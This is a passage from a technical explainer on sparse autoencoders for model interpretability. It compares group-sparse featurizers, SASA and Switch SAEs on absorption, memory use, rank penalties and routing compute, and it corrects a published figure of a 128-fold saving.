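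The main comparison used a reconstruction accuracy of R² = 0.8, at which DINOv3's reconstructed activations worked almost as well as the originals for classifying and segmenting images. The Grassmannian featurizer gave its shortest descriptions with groups of two to four, with the clearest optimum near three. The vanilla version did best with groups of one to three, while the group lasso tolerated larger groups. Description length changed little near these optima, and the researchers trust the direction of the effect more than any exact size.

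The sweep held the number of groups fixed, so an SAE with groups of three did three times as much encoder arithmetic as the flat SAE it beat. As the dictionary widened, the best group size fell and the groups' advantage in reconstruction shrank. Fel and colleagues explain the smaller advantage by the ability of a wide dictionary to cover one concept with several small groups. The widest SAE in the sweep had 131,072 features, 1/128 of the running example's width. If the trend continues, groups will help least at the widths where encoder compute is the biggest problem.

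Making groups larger than a concept needs is wasteful, because the encoder's compute rises in proportion to the group size, b. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun used the stable rank to measure how many dimensions each group occupied. The stable rank is near one if a single direction dominates and near b if all directions contribute equally. The earlier figure of two to four dimensions is their average across 32,000 DINOv3 concepts. Groups of 16 rarely had a stable rank above four, yet scoring them takes four times as much compute as scoring the same number of groups of four.

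An obvious remedy is to mix group sizes. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram tried this on synthetic data like that of Fel and colleagues. They used 128 single features, 38 groups of two and 90 groups of three. This mix has 474 features, compared with 768 in 256 groups of three, so it would have cut the encoder's arithmetic by 38%.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried using groups of different sizes, but none of their four selection rules worked. Under ordinary group top-k, the larger groups tended to have larger norms and took over concepts that needed only one dimension. Dividing each norm by the square root of the group's size favored the smaller groups too much, and two further rules also failed. They calculated that the right assignment of concepts to groups would give a lower loss than equal-sized groups. Training didn't find that assignment, apparently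 because moving a concept out of the group that learned it early on would temporarily raise the loss.

### SASA's results on language models

Dalili and Mahdavi tested groups on language models. They fixed the total number of features and divided it by the group size to get the number of groups, so encoding with a SASA takes as much compute as encoding with a flat SAE of equal width. The GPT-2 version had 2,048 groups of six features, and the Mistral-7B version had 4,096 groups of eight. Both kept ten groups active.

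The main quality measure was absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature already encodes the same information. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because the SAE's snake feature already encodes the first letter. Someone relying on the general feature would then wrongly conclude that the model had not represented that letter. The benchmark measures such gaps in first-letter features.

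| Measure | GPT-2, flat | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral-7B, flat | Mistral-7B, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active features | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| Explained variance | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Mean absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 18.3% |
| Full absorption | 49.6% | 4.7% | 23.3% | 11.9% |

Full absorption counts the cases where none of the letter's main features fires and a single other feature accounts for much of the signal. On Mistral-7B, SASA explained more variance than the flat SAE with fewer than a third as many active features. However, other researchers trained the flat SAEs in this table, with different methods and more training text, so the differences can't all be due to grouping.

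A second test on GPT-2 removed that problem by training every design on the same data with the same schedule:

| Design | Mean absorption | Explained variance | Automated interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat top-k | 11.4% | 99.3% | 0.831 |
| BatchTopK | 19.2% | 99.3% | 0.840 |
| SASA | 4.6% | 98.9% | 0.833 |

BatchTopK is a flat SAE that limits the total number of active features across a batch, so some activations can use more features than others. Grouping still cut absorption by more than half, but the gap to the flat SAE was about 7 percentage points instead of 31. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and the interpretability scores were almost the same.

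Two equivalent SASAs could get different absorption scores, because the benchmark evaluates each score separately and a group's directions can rotate without changing what the SAE does.

Fel and colleagues doubt that groups suit language as well as they suit images. They suspect that block sparsity applied directly to language or video would impose the wrong structure, and suggest that hierarchical or temporal designs might fit better. SASA's results are evidence against the strongest form of that view, but they come from two fairly small models and from SAEs with at most 32,768 features.

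### An earlier attempt that failed

*Negative Results on Group SAEs* (2025) had already reported disappointing results with groups on language models. In it, Josh Engels describes about three months of work with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann. They used groups of two and, as in the group lasso featurizer, a penalty that adds up the groups' norms. Two features that fire together therefore incur a smaller penalty if they belong to the same group.

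The team began with synthetic data made from 1,600 ellipses in 200 dimensions, with an average of 16 present in each data point. Flat SAEs found the right planes but used many features for each one, and doubling the width from 12,800 to 25,600 features roughly doubled the number per plane. At first, the group SAEs learned the same direction twice in each group. An extra loss term fixed this by making the two directions perpendicular, but several groups still shared each plane, and the team never solved this.

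A wider flat SAE had a larger f in the earlier ratio br/f, which should have favoured groups. But the groups' r was well above one, which removed much of that advantage.

On GPT-2, the group SAEs explained slightly more variance than an older type of flat SAE at the same sparsity. Features in the same group often had related meanings. The planes for weekdays and months still needed many features, although individual features tended to fire on several neighbouring months. The team also tried group top-k, but it worked badly and they didn't investigate it much further. Engels concluded that the results were negative in the sense that they "don't seem to accomplish anything useful", and questioned whether groups could beat simpler methods such as clustering a flat SAE's features after training.

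Whether scores can be negative may explain part of the difference from later work. Engels notes that activations in the flat SAEs couldn't be negative, and describes the group SAE as a normal SAE with a different penalty. If the same restriction applied, a group of two could only cover the wedge between its directions, and no single group could have represented a whole ellipse. The group lasso featurizer uses much the same penalty with signed scores and recovered the synthetic shapes well. Fel and colleagues also raised the recovery of SMixAE, an expert-based design, from 0.71 to 0.85 by giving it signed scores and group top-k.

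### Groups still split concepts

Signed scores don't fully solve the problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained Grassmannian featurizers on synthetic data with the same numbers of factors, dimensions and training samples as Fel and colleagues, and got a mean R² of 0.77. Fel and colleagues got 0.93, but they reported the best of many settings, which may explain part of the gap. A flat SAE with the same number of parameters as the Grassmannian featurizers scored 0.36.

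Clustering the flat SAE's features after training, the simpler method Engels had in mind, raised its score to as much as 0.65. When some factors tended to occur together, the best clustering method's score fell to 0.59, while the groups' score stayed at 0.77. The groups therefore outperformed clustering, but by less than they outperformed the raw flat SAE.

The lost accuracy came largely from factors that split between groups. These factors almost always split between exactly two groups, which covered nearly perpendicular parts of the factor. Splitting happened with 128, 256 and 512 groups, so even having one group per factor didn't prevent it. Allowing more active groups made splitting worse, and with eight active groups for four factors, every factor split. Across ten training runs with different random starting points, each factor landed in a single group at least once, so a single group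 could capture any of the shapes.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 of these pairs through training. Both groups in a pair began to specialize in the same factor at about the same time, and their subspaces grew more alike before moving apart. The researchers suggest that each group learns from the data points on which it fires, which reinforces its differences from its partner. Once the two groups have split the factor, removing either would raise the error, so training keeps both.

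This seems to conflict with Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem that if a group has at least as many dimensions as a concept, every lowest-loss solution puts the whole concept in one group. But the theorem covers only a single concept with one active group, and it relies on SASA's training penalty, which the Grassmannian featurizer lacks. It also doesn't show that training will reach such a solution.

Splitting appeared in real models too. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained group-sparse SAEs on DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model, and tried to change the models' behaviour by switching off groups. Most concepts were spread over several groups, so they had to switch off quite a few at once to see an effect. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) starts from the same finding and guides the training of groups with objects in images, which stand in for concepts.

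### Tournament Top-K

Jerpelea and Ananthram's own remedy is a more expensive selection rule, Tournament Top-K, which stops overlapping groups from being active together. For each activation it works as follows:

1. Sort the groups by norm and start with an empty list of winners.
2. Compare the next group with every group already on the list.
3. If it overlaps one of them by more than 0.1, skip it and record a win for the group on the list. Otherwise, add it to the list.
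4. Stop when the list has s groups.

The overlap measures how similar two groups' subspaces are, counting only the directions the groups use. If the overlap between two groups exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins beats the other whenever they compete again. The lower threshold isn't enough on its own, because early in training it correctly identifies a split only about a third of the time. Comparisons start after about 16 passes through the data, which gives the groups time to specialize.

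If two groups share a concept, the rule allows only one of them to be active at a time. Each then has to learn the whole concept, so their overlap rises until the same one is always selected. On synthetic data with correlated factors, the rule increased the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

The straightforward implementation keeps a table of the overlap between every pair of groups. For 32,768 groups, the largest number in the DINOv3 sweep, the table has about 10⁹ entries and takes 4.3 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. With groups of three, the table is 14 times the size of the dictionary. The table is symmetric, so storing each pair only once would halve its size.

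The table also goes out of date as the dictionary changes. Rebuilding it means comparing every direction with every other, which takes about 2(Gb)²d FLOPs, as much as scoring Gb activations. At this size, one rebuild takes as much compute as the encoder's forward pass on 12 batches of 8,192 activations, so rebuilding every 100 steps would add about 12% to the encoder's compute. In the running example, with 4.2 million groups, the table would take up 70 terabytes and each rebuild would take as much compute as encoding 2,048 batches.

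An implementation could instead skip the table and compute overlaps only for the pairs of groups it compares. One comparison takes about 2b²d FLOPs, or 262,000 in the running example. If the rule considers 32 groups to fill 16 places and compares each with an average of eight earlier winners, the 256 comparisons would take about 1/4,000 of the encoder's arithmetic. The software would still have to store wins for the pairs it had compared and track which directions each group uses.

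The scan is harder to speed up. Whether a group joins the list depends on which groups joined before it, so a GPU can't check all the groups for one activation at once. It can process many activations in parallel, but the scan will go much further down the ranking for some than for others. The shortlist from the encoder therefore has to be sorted and longer than s, with a fallback for when the scan reaches the end of it too soon.

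Jerpelea and Ananthram report results for Tournament Top-K only on synthetic data, with 256 groups of three in 128 dimensions. At that size, a full overlap table has 65,536 entries and takes about a quarter of a megabyte, so the results don't show how much memory and compute a wide dictionary would need.

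## Memory for activations and per-group projections

Training the running example takes about 3.6 terabytes of memory, the full capacity of 45 80-gigabyte GPUs, even without a table of overlaps between groups. This figure assumes 16-bit scores, weights and gradients. Adam's two running averages per parameter, called moments, usually need 32 bits each.

| Item | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
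| Pre-activations for one batch | 137 billion | 275 GB |
| Encoder and decoder weights | 275 billion | 550 GB |
| Gradients of those weights | 275 billion | 550 GB |
| Adam's two moments | 550 billion | 2,200 GB |

Some training recipes also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, which would add another 1.1 terabytes.

Adam's moments take up over 60% of the memory in the running example, but Gao and colleagues found that pre-activations took up much of theirs. The difference is probably due to batch size. In the formats above, pre-activations take 2BM bytes and the other three items together take 24Md bytes, so the ratio is B/(12d) at any width. This ratio is 1/12 in the running example. At the batch size of 131,072 that Gao and colleagues mostly used, the example's pre-activations would grow to 4.4 terabytes and exceed the other three items combined. For GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors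 are much shorter, pre-activations at that batch size would be 14 times as large as the other three items combined.

Ordinary code can need far more memory than one array of this size takes. In the training tests by chanind-goodfire, one 16-bit array of scores for 524,288 features and 4,096 activations would take 4 gibibytes. Recomputing the widest arrays piece by piece instead of storing them cut peak memory from 44.6 to 22.9 gibibytes, a saving equal to 5.4 such arrays. The saving at 786,432 features was also 5.4 arrays. In the running example, that many arrays would take 1.5 terabytes.

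An earlier version of the same code used about twice the memory it needed. It kept a few small quantities, such as biases, in 32-bit format for numerical safety, and combining them with the widest array converted that whole array to 32 bits. Fixing this reduced peak memory from 42.7 to 22.5 gibibytes.

### Chunking, fusing and sharding

Pre-activations are the easiest item to shrink because the software can discard most of them once the SAE has selected its features. A top-k SAE selects features for each activation separately, so the software can score 512 activations, keep the 64 best features for each, discard the other scores and start on the next 512. This reduces the memory for pre-activations from 275 to 17 gigabytes without changing the result. With sparse kernels, the backward pass uses only the selected features, so the software does not need to recompute the discarded scores.

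Each chunk requires reading the encoder weights again, which limits how small the chunks can usefully be. On the GPU assumed earlier, memory traffic would limit the encoder's speed if chunks had fewer than about 300 activations. The pre-activations for a chunk of 300 activations take about 10 gigabytes.

BatchTopK selects across the whole batch, so it can't process chunks of the batch independently. The BatchTopK training code from chanind-goodfire instead processed blocks of 65,536 features and kept one selection pool for the whole batch. Its recomputation made each training step 31% to 39% slower.

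A fused selection step stores only the shortlists described earlier, not the full array of scores. If a GPU divides the features among 128 workers, their shortlists for a batch take 0.4 gigabytes in total, at two bytes per score and four per index. Group-sparse SAEs can also work in chunks, because the methods of Fel and colleagues and of Dalili and Mahdavi both select groups separately for each activation.

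Neither method reduces the 3.3 terabytes for weights, gradients and moments. Sharding, which splits the SAE across GPUs, reduces the memory needed on each GPU but leaves the total unchanged. With the features divided among 64 GPUs, each GPU would hold 262,144 features and need about 56 gigabytes. Dividing only the batch would help far less, because every GPU would still have to hold the full 3.3 terabytes.

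The software can reduce the total memory for gradients by storing only their nonzero rows. In the running example, a batch selects at most 524,288 different features, and their encoder and decoder gradients take at most 17 gigabytes. The optimizer can treat the missing rows as zero.

### Storing the moments in fewer bits

Adam's moments are harder to reduce because every parameter needs its own, even the parameters of features that rarely fire. In the running example, storing the moments would take 1.1 terabytes in 16 bits and 550 gigabytes in 8 bits.

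chanind-goodfire tested both formats on SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2b, a small language model. On 113 standard classification tasks, 8-bit moments had no measurable effect on how well the features performed. A harder test used the tokens at the start of each text, whose activations are about 14 times as large as usual and which the training data left out. On those tokens, 8-bit moments made the reconstruction error 23 times as large as full precision did. With 16-bit moments, the error was only 1.2 times as large, although this figure comes from a single training run.

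Stochastic rounding brought the 8-bit figure down to 2.1. This method rounds each number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so small updates are preserved on average. It needed no extra memory and lengthened each training step by about 1.6%.

At 1,048,576 features, storing the optimizer's moments in 4 bits instead of 8 raised peak training memory from 45.5 to 77.3 gibibytes. The stored moments were about half the size, but the optimizer library expanded all of them to 32 bits at once during each update, and these temporary copies took 36 gibibytes.

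### Basis vectors or projectors

A group also needs a stored description of its subspace. Suppose its directions are perpendicular and have length one. The software can store them as the b rows of D_g, which takes bd numbers, or multiply them out into a projector:

P_g = D_gᵀ D_g

The projector is a d-by-d matrix that maps any activation to the nearest point in the group's subspace. It takes d² numbers, or d/b times as many as the basis vectors. For a group of three in an activation space with 768 dimensions:

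| Stored form | Numbers per group | Memory for 32,768 groups at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Three basis vectors | 3 × 768 = 2,304 | 151 MB |
| Explicit projector | 768 × 768 = 589,824 | 38.7 GB |

The explicit form is 256 times larger. The projector is symmetric, so storing only half of it would reduce the factor to about 128. In the running example with groups of four, the full projectors would take 563 terabytes, compared with 275 gigabytes for the basis vectors.

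The explicit form has little to offer in return, because the basis vectors can do the same work with less arithmetic. To project an activation, the software computes the group's b scores, D_g x, and then adds up the directions weighted by those scores:

P_g x = D_gᵀ(D_g x)

This takes about 4bd FLOPs. The explicit projector takes 2d², which is 128 times as many in the example above. Selecting groups doesn't require computing the projection, because ‖P_g x‖ equals ‖D_g x‖.

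One attraction of projectors is that they don't depend on the choice of basis. Two groups may store different directions for the same subspace, but their projectors will be identical. Basis vectors can still reveal the match through a much smaller calculation:

tr(P_g P_h) = ‖D_g D_hᵀ‖²

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the right-hand side adds up the squares of just b² numbers.

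The basis vectors are also close to the smallest possible description of a group's subspace. Specifying a b-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes b(d − b) independent numbers. For groups of three with d = 768, that is 2,295 numbers, only nine fewer than the 2,304 in the basis vectors.

If the encoder and decoder are separate, as in SASA and the vanilla featurizer, the group's map from input to reconstruction is D_gᵀE_g. Its two factors contain 2bd numbers, which is less than d² when b is below d/2. The same choice arises in hierarchical SAEs, such as the one by Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), if each parent concept has its own projection.

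### Tied weights and the QR step

The Grassmannian featurizer uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, which halves the number of weights and so the gradients and moments. In the running example, weights fall from 550 to 275 gigabytes and Adam's moments from 2.2 to 1.1 terabytes. Because the pre-activations stay the same, the total falls by a little less than half, from 3.6 to 1.9 terabytes. Storing the moments in 8 bits would reduce the total further, to about 1.1 terabytes.

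The learned scale γ makes up for the signal strength lost by tying the weights, and adds only one parameter. The vanilla featurizer of Fel and colleagues also starts with matching encoder and decoder directions, which prevents most dead groups. But it must store both sets of weights because they diverge during training.

In the Grassmannian version, Adam's updates gradually pull the directions away from being perpendicular and unit-length. Fel and colleagues correct this with a QR decomposition, which factors a matrix into perpendicular unit vectors and a small triangular matrix. They keep only the vectors, and because the groups drift slowly, one QR step every 20 updates is enough.

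The usual algorithm takes about 2b²d FLOPs to factor one group and another 2b²d to write out its new directions. Since there are G groups and M = bG, the arithmetic compares with the encoder's as follows:

QR for all groups: 4b²dG = 4bMd

Average per update: 4bMd / 20 = bMd / 5

Encoder forward pass: 2MdB

QR ÷ encoder: b / (10B)

With groups of three and the batch size of 8,192 that Fel and colleagues used, the QR step adds about 1/27,000 to the encoder's forward arithmetic. This fraction doesn't depend on the dictionary's width, so it would be the same with millions of features.

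In the running example, each QR step has to read and rewrite the 275-gigabyte dictionary, which averages out to 27 gigabytes of memory traffic per update. On the assumed GPU, moving that much data takes about 0.4% as long as the encoder's forward pass. That is still small, though for groups of four it is roughly 75 times the ratio of their FLOP counts.

A careless implementation could take much longer. With groups of four, the running example needs 4.2 million separate decompositions. If the software launched each one individually, at five microseconds per launch, the launches alone would take 21 seconds, or about one second per update. By comparison, the encoder's forward pass would take a little over two seconds at an H100's peak rate. A batched routine avoids most of these launches, but it leaves the GPU's matrix units mostly idle because each matrix is only four columns wide and the algorithm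 processes the columns in order.

Because the groups stay close to perpendicular, a simpler correction may work. The software could compute the b-by-b matrix D_g D_gᵀ for each group and use its small deviation from the identity to adjust the directions. Most of that work is matrix products, which GPUs can process in large batches.

### SASA's rank penalty

SASA doesn't require perpendicular directions. The training penalty that Dalili and Mahdavi use to limit each group's dimensions is:

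λ Σ_g ‖D_gᵀE_g‖_*

The symbol ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The singular values measure how strongly the group's map acts along each of its independent directions. Shrinking the smaller ones towards zero lets a group of eight behave like a group of three if its concept has only three dimensions.

Computing the penalty directly would mean forming a d-by-d matrix for every group and finding its singular values. Dalili and Mahdavi avoid separate singular value decompositions with an identity that the software can evaluate for many groups at once:

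‖W_g‖_* = tr((W_gᵀW_g)^½), where W_g = D_gᵀE_g

As written, the identity still contains a d-by-d matrix. But W_g has at most b nonzero singular values, and their squares are the eigenvalues of a b-by-b matrix:

(D_g D_gᵀ)(E_g E_gᵀ)

The software therefore needs only two small products per group, followed by the sum of the square roots of b eigenvalues. It can compute that sum with a batched eigenvalue routine or an iterative matrix square root, which uses mostly matrix products.

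The small form saves a lot of memory at the sizes Dalili and Mahdavi trained. Their SASA for Mistral-7B has 4,096 groups of eight and activation vectors of length 4,096. Storing every W_g at once in 16 bits would take 137 gigabytes, more than the 80-gigabyte A100 they used for each training run could hold. The small matrices D_g D_gᵀ and E_g E_gᵀ for all groups take about 2 megabytes in 32 bits. For a GPT-2 version with 4,096 groups of six, the W_g matrices would take 4.8 gigabytes and the small matrices about 1.2 megabytes.

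The added arithmetic is also small. Forming the two small matrices takes 4b²d FLOPs per group, and the backward pass takes about as much again. The total across all groups is 8bMd FLOPs, or 4b/B of the encoder's forward arithmetic. At SASA's batch size of 4,096, that is about 0.6% for GPT-2 and 0.8% for Mistral-7B. This addition hardly affects total training time on Mistral-7B, because running the language model to produce the activations took about 25 times as long as SASA's forward and backward passes.

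At larger widths, the penalty's main drawback is that its gradient isn't sparse. It changes every group at every step, including groups that no activation selected, so the software can no longer store gradients only for the selected features. The running example would again need the full 550 gigabytes. An optimizer could avoid storing the penalty's gradient by computing it one group at a time, just before updating each group.

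Another option is to replace the nuclear norm penalty with ½(‖D_g‖² + ‖E_g‖²). This is ordinary weight decay, which needs no eigenvalues and which optimizers already apply one parameter at a time. The two penalties differ during training, but the smallest value of this sum among all pairs of factors that give the same map equals the map's nuclear norm.

The penalty doesn't reduce memory during training because every group keeps all b directions. After training, one could remove the directions that a group barely uses. In a test on synthetic data, Dalili and Mahdavi found that the penalty lowered the effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a group uses, from 7.1 to 4.2 for groups that matched one-dimensional concepts. Groups that matched eight-dimensional concepts stayed at 7.9. The groups for one-dimensional concepts still used about four times as many dimensions as they needed.

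The block-sparse featurizers would save different amounts this way. In groups of 16, Fel and colleagues found an effective rank of roughly 10 for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, but under 3 for the group lasso. Effective rank is only a rough guide to how many directions the software could safely remove, since a weak direction may still matter for some inputs.

### How experts change the memory bill

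Dividing the dictionary among experts affects the pre-activations and the stored parameters differently. The table shows the running example as a flat SAE and as two Switch SAEs with 128 experts, one width-matched and one FLOP-matched.

| Item | Flat | Switch, width-matched | Switch, FLOP-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total features | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 2.1 billion |
| Pre-activations | 275 GB | 2.1 GB | 275 GB |
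| Weights | 550 GB | 550 GB | 70 TB |
| Gradients | 550 GB | 550 GB | 70 TB |
| Adam's moments | 2.2 TB | 2.2 TB | 281 TB |

The width-matched SAE computes scores for only one expert's 131,072 features per activation, so the pre-activations take up 128 times less memory. Total memory falls by only 8%, because every expert's weights and moments still have to be stored in case another activation in the batch needs them. The router adds about a million weights, or 2 megabytes. It made up at most 0.3% of the parameters in every experiment by Mudide and colleagues.

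A flat SAE can get most of this memory saving without a router. Processing 512 activations at a time reduces the memory for its pre-activations to 17 gigabytes, and a fused selection step reduces it further. Saving memory is therefore a weak reason to use experts at equal width, although they still save arithmetic.

The FLOP-matched SAE has 128 times as many features, and its weights, gradients and moments grow by the same factor. Its pre-activations don't grow, because each activation still goes to a single expert with 16.8 million features. When Mudide and colleagues describe memory costs as roughly constant in their FLOP-matched tests, they mean the memory for pre-activations.

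Adding experts can greatly increase the memory needed for weights, gradients and moments. The Switch SAE experiments on GPT-2 small used 24,576 features per expert and a batch size of 8,192. In the number formats used here, the pre-activations would take 0.4 gigabytes with any number of experts. The weights, gradients and moments would take 0.45 gigabytes for the flat SAE and 3.6 gigabytes for a Switch SAE with eight experts, so total memory would rise almost fivefold, to about 4 gigabytes. That is easily manageable for GPT-2 small, but in the running example, eight experts of 16.8 million features each would raise the total from 3.6 to about 27 terabytes.

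The flat SAE also needs less memory when the designs are compared at equal reconstruction quality. Mudide and colleagues found that Switch SAEs trained to convergence needed more features, and so more parameters, to match a flat SAE's reconstruction error, although the gap narrowed as the SAEs grew. Placing the experts on separate GPUs would distribute those parameters without reducing their total size.

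## Routing each activation to one expert

A Switch SAE chooses an expert first, so unlike the grouped designs, it doesn't have to score all M features. Mudide and colleagues presented the design at ICLR in 2025, adapting it from the language model in *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021). That model replaced some layers with many parallel experts and sent each token to one of them, so it could have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token.

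### How the router learns

For each activation x, a Switch SAE goes through five steps:

1. Subtract a learned offset b_router from x and multiply the result by the router's matrix, which has one row per expert. This gives N scores.
2. Convert the scores to probabilities p_1 to p_N with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the total.
3. Choose the expert i with the highest probability.
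4. Subtract b_pre from x, score the M/N features of expert i, and keep the k highest scores.
5. Decode those scores with the expert's own directions, multiply the result by p_i, and add b_pre.

In one line:

x̂ = p_i W_dec,i TopK(W_enc,i (x − b_pre)) + b_pre

The multiplication by p_i is there for training. A tiny change in the router's weights almost never changes which expert comes first, so the choice in step 3 gives the router no gradient. Scaling the output by p_i makes the reconstruction depend smoothly on the router. Write r for x − b_pre and y for the expert's output before scaling. The loss and its derivative are then

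L = ‖r − p_i y‖²

∂L/∂p_i = −2 y · (r − p_i y)

Suppose y points in the same direction as r but is twice as long. The reconstruction is perfect at p_i = 0.5. At p_i = 0.4 it is 20% too short, so the gradient pushes p_i up. If y is nearly orthogonal to r, the gradient pushes p_i down.

This gradient doesn't show how well the other experts would have done, because the software never computes their outputs. The router switches to a better expert only if the current one does badly enough for its probability to drop below the other's. Fedus and colleagues found that a router can learn using one expert at a time, although earlier researchers had thought it needed to compare at least two to learn anything.

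As a side effect, a feature's score no longer equals its contribution to the reconstruction. A score of 10 contributes 9 when the router gives the expert a probability of 0.9, and 5 when the probability is 0.5. Comparisons of a feature's strength across inputs should therefore use its score multiplied by the router's probability.

The softmax can also make training unstable at low precision. A 32-expert model that Fedus and colleagues trained entirely in 16-bit numbers diverged. Running only the router in 32 bits fixed this and kept the full speed of 16-bit training. In an SAE with thousands of experts, the router accounts for a much larger share of the arithmetic, so the same fix might slow training noticeably.

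### Keeping all the experts in use

A router left alone tends to send most activations to a few experts. Those experts get more training, which improves their outputs and raises their probabilities further. The arithmetic per activation stays the same, since each activation still goes to one expert of the same size, but much of the dictionary goes unused. If the router in the running example sent every activation to the same expert out of 128, the SAE would use only 131,072 of its 16.8 million features.

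The Switch SAE discourages this with a second loss term, which it takes from the Switch Transformer:

L_total = L_reconstruction + α N Σ_i f_i P_i

Here f_i is the fraction of the batch routed to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert over the batch. With even routing, both equal 1/N and the sum times N is 1. If the router sends everything to one expert with full confidence, the result is N.

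Only P_i has a gradient, because f_i counts discrete choices. The derivative with respect to P_i is αN f_i, which is proportional to the share of activations the expert receives. With four experts and α = 3, the derivative is 8.4 for an expert that receives 70% of the batch and 1.2 for one that receives 10%. Training therefore shifts probability away from experts that receive more activations.

Mudide and colleagues set the balancing weight α to 3 after trying a range of values, while Fedus and colleagues used 0.01. The Switch SAE needs a larger weight for the balancing term to have any effect, because its main loss is a squared error summed over hundreds of dimensions, which can be far larger than a language model's prediction loss. The 300-fold difference in α therefore doesn't mean that the Switch SAE balances its experts 300 times as strongly. The weight may also need retuning for a model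 whose activations differ in scale from those of GPT-2 small.

If the balancing loss has too large a weight, the router has to use the experts evenly even when one kind of text is much more common than another, so it splits the common kind among several experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes this conflict between balance and specialization in language models, along with an alternative that has no balancing loss. The alternative adds a bias to each expert's score before the selection, then lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones after each batch. This would add almost no arithmetic to a Switch SAE.

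### The best number of experts

A flat encoder does Md multiplications per activation. A Switch SAE does Nd in the router and (M/N)d in the chosen expert, so its total is

(N + M/N) d

More experts make each expert smaller but the router larger. The total is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

1 − M/N² = 0, so N = √M

At that point the router and the expert each do d√M multiplications, and the encoder does √M/2 times less arithmetic than a flat one. In the running example, the minimum is at 4,096 experts of 4,096 features each, which reduces the arithmetic by a factor of 2,048.

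A full training step has a different optimum, because the router's gradients are dense. The softmax links all N probabilities, so every activation affects every row of the router. If the software computes the gradients for the router's matrix and offset with ordinary products, the router needs about 3Nd multiplications instead of Nd. The expert can use the sparse kernels described earlier, which leave its encoder's forward pass as the only dense part. With k active features, the saving over a flat SAE that uses the same kernels is

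(M + 4k) / (3N + M/N + 4k)

The table applies both formulas to the running example, with k = 64.

| Experts | Features per expert | Router's share of encoder arithmetic | Encoder saving | Training-step saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 131,072 | 0.1% | 128-fold | 127-fold |
| 1,024 | 16,384 | 6% | 964-fold | 851-fold |
| 2,048 | 8,192 | 20% | 1,638-fold | 1,150-fold |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 50% | 2,048-fold | 1,008-fold |
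| 16,384 | 1,024 | 94% | 964-fold | 333-fold |

The best number of experts for a training step is √(M/3), or about 2,400. Using half or twice as many adds little compute.

There is also little reason to use that many experts. Suppose the activations come from the middle of a language model with 70 billion parameters. Producing one activation takes about 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, and training the flat SAE on it takes 2.7 × 10¹¹. With 128 experts, the SAE's part falls to 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs and the combined total falls 4.8-fold. With 4,096 experts, the total falls 4.9-fold. The extra experts would be worthwhile only if the researchers saved the activations and trained many SAEs on them.

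### Testing the 128-fold saving

The best-known claim for the Switch SAE is that it reduces FLOPs per activation by "up to 128x" at equal width. The figure is for an SAE with 24,576 features and 128 experts. It is based on each activation using only 1/128 of the dictionary, and it excludes the router's computation.

The cost formula that Mudide and colleagues give does include it. They count dN + 2Md/N multiplications for a Switch SAE, which covers the router and a dense encoder and decoder for the chosen expert. The flat SAE takes 2Md on the same basis. Each of the 128 experts has 192 features, so the saving is

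2M / (N + 2M/N) = 49,152 / (128 + 384) = 49,152 / 512 = 96

No number of experts would give a 128-fold reduction in compute at this width. The formula peaks at about 111-fold, near 222 experts. Beyond that, adding experts increases the router's compute by more than it reduces the selected expert's.

The formula also includes a dense decoder in both designs, which overstates the compute the flat SAE needs. Under the sparse-decoder convention of *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, with k = 64, the forward pass takes 24,640d multiplications for the flat SAE and 384d for the Switch SAE, a 64-fold reduction.

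For a full training step, the count follows the list of optimizations by Gao and colleagues. The flat SAE needs one dense encoder pass and four sparse computations:

M + 4k = 24,576 + 256 = 24,832

The Switch SAE needs the router's three dense products, one pass through a small encoder, and the same four sparse computations:

3N + M/N + 4k = 384 + 192 + 256 = 832

The ratio is about 30. This count leaves out the optimizer, the selection steps and the gradient of b_pre. It also assumes that the software computes only the chosen expert, which the released training code apparently didn't do. If the software also handled the gradient of b_router the way Gao and colleagues handle that of b_pre, the router would need 2N instead of 3N, and the ratio would rise to about 35.

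The router holds only about 0.3% of this SAE's parameters but does a much larger share of the computation, because every activation uses the whole router and only one of the 128 experts. The router accounts for a quarter of the multiplications in the dense formula (128 of 512), a third in the sparse forward pass (128 of 384), and 46% in the sparse training step (384 of 832). This gap widens as the dictionary grows. With 4,096 experts in the running example, the router would hold about 0.01% of the parameters and do half of the encoder's arithmetic.

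Routers can also take up a large share of a language model's parameters. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a model with 1,024 small experts in each of eight layers had 10% of its parameters in its routers. Compressing each activation to a shorter vector before scoring the experts cut the routers' parameters by about 80%. A Switch SAE could do the same. If the running example first compressed each activation to 256 numbers, a router for 4,096 experts would take about 3 million multiplications instead of 34 million. However, the compression might discard information that the router needs to choose well.

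The 128-fold figure is more accurate for wide dictionaries. With 16.8 million features and 128 experts, the router is much smaller than an expert, and the corrected saving for a training step is 127-fold. The correction matters mostly for the small SAEs on which researchers have tested the design.

### Results at equal arithmetic

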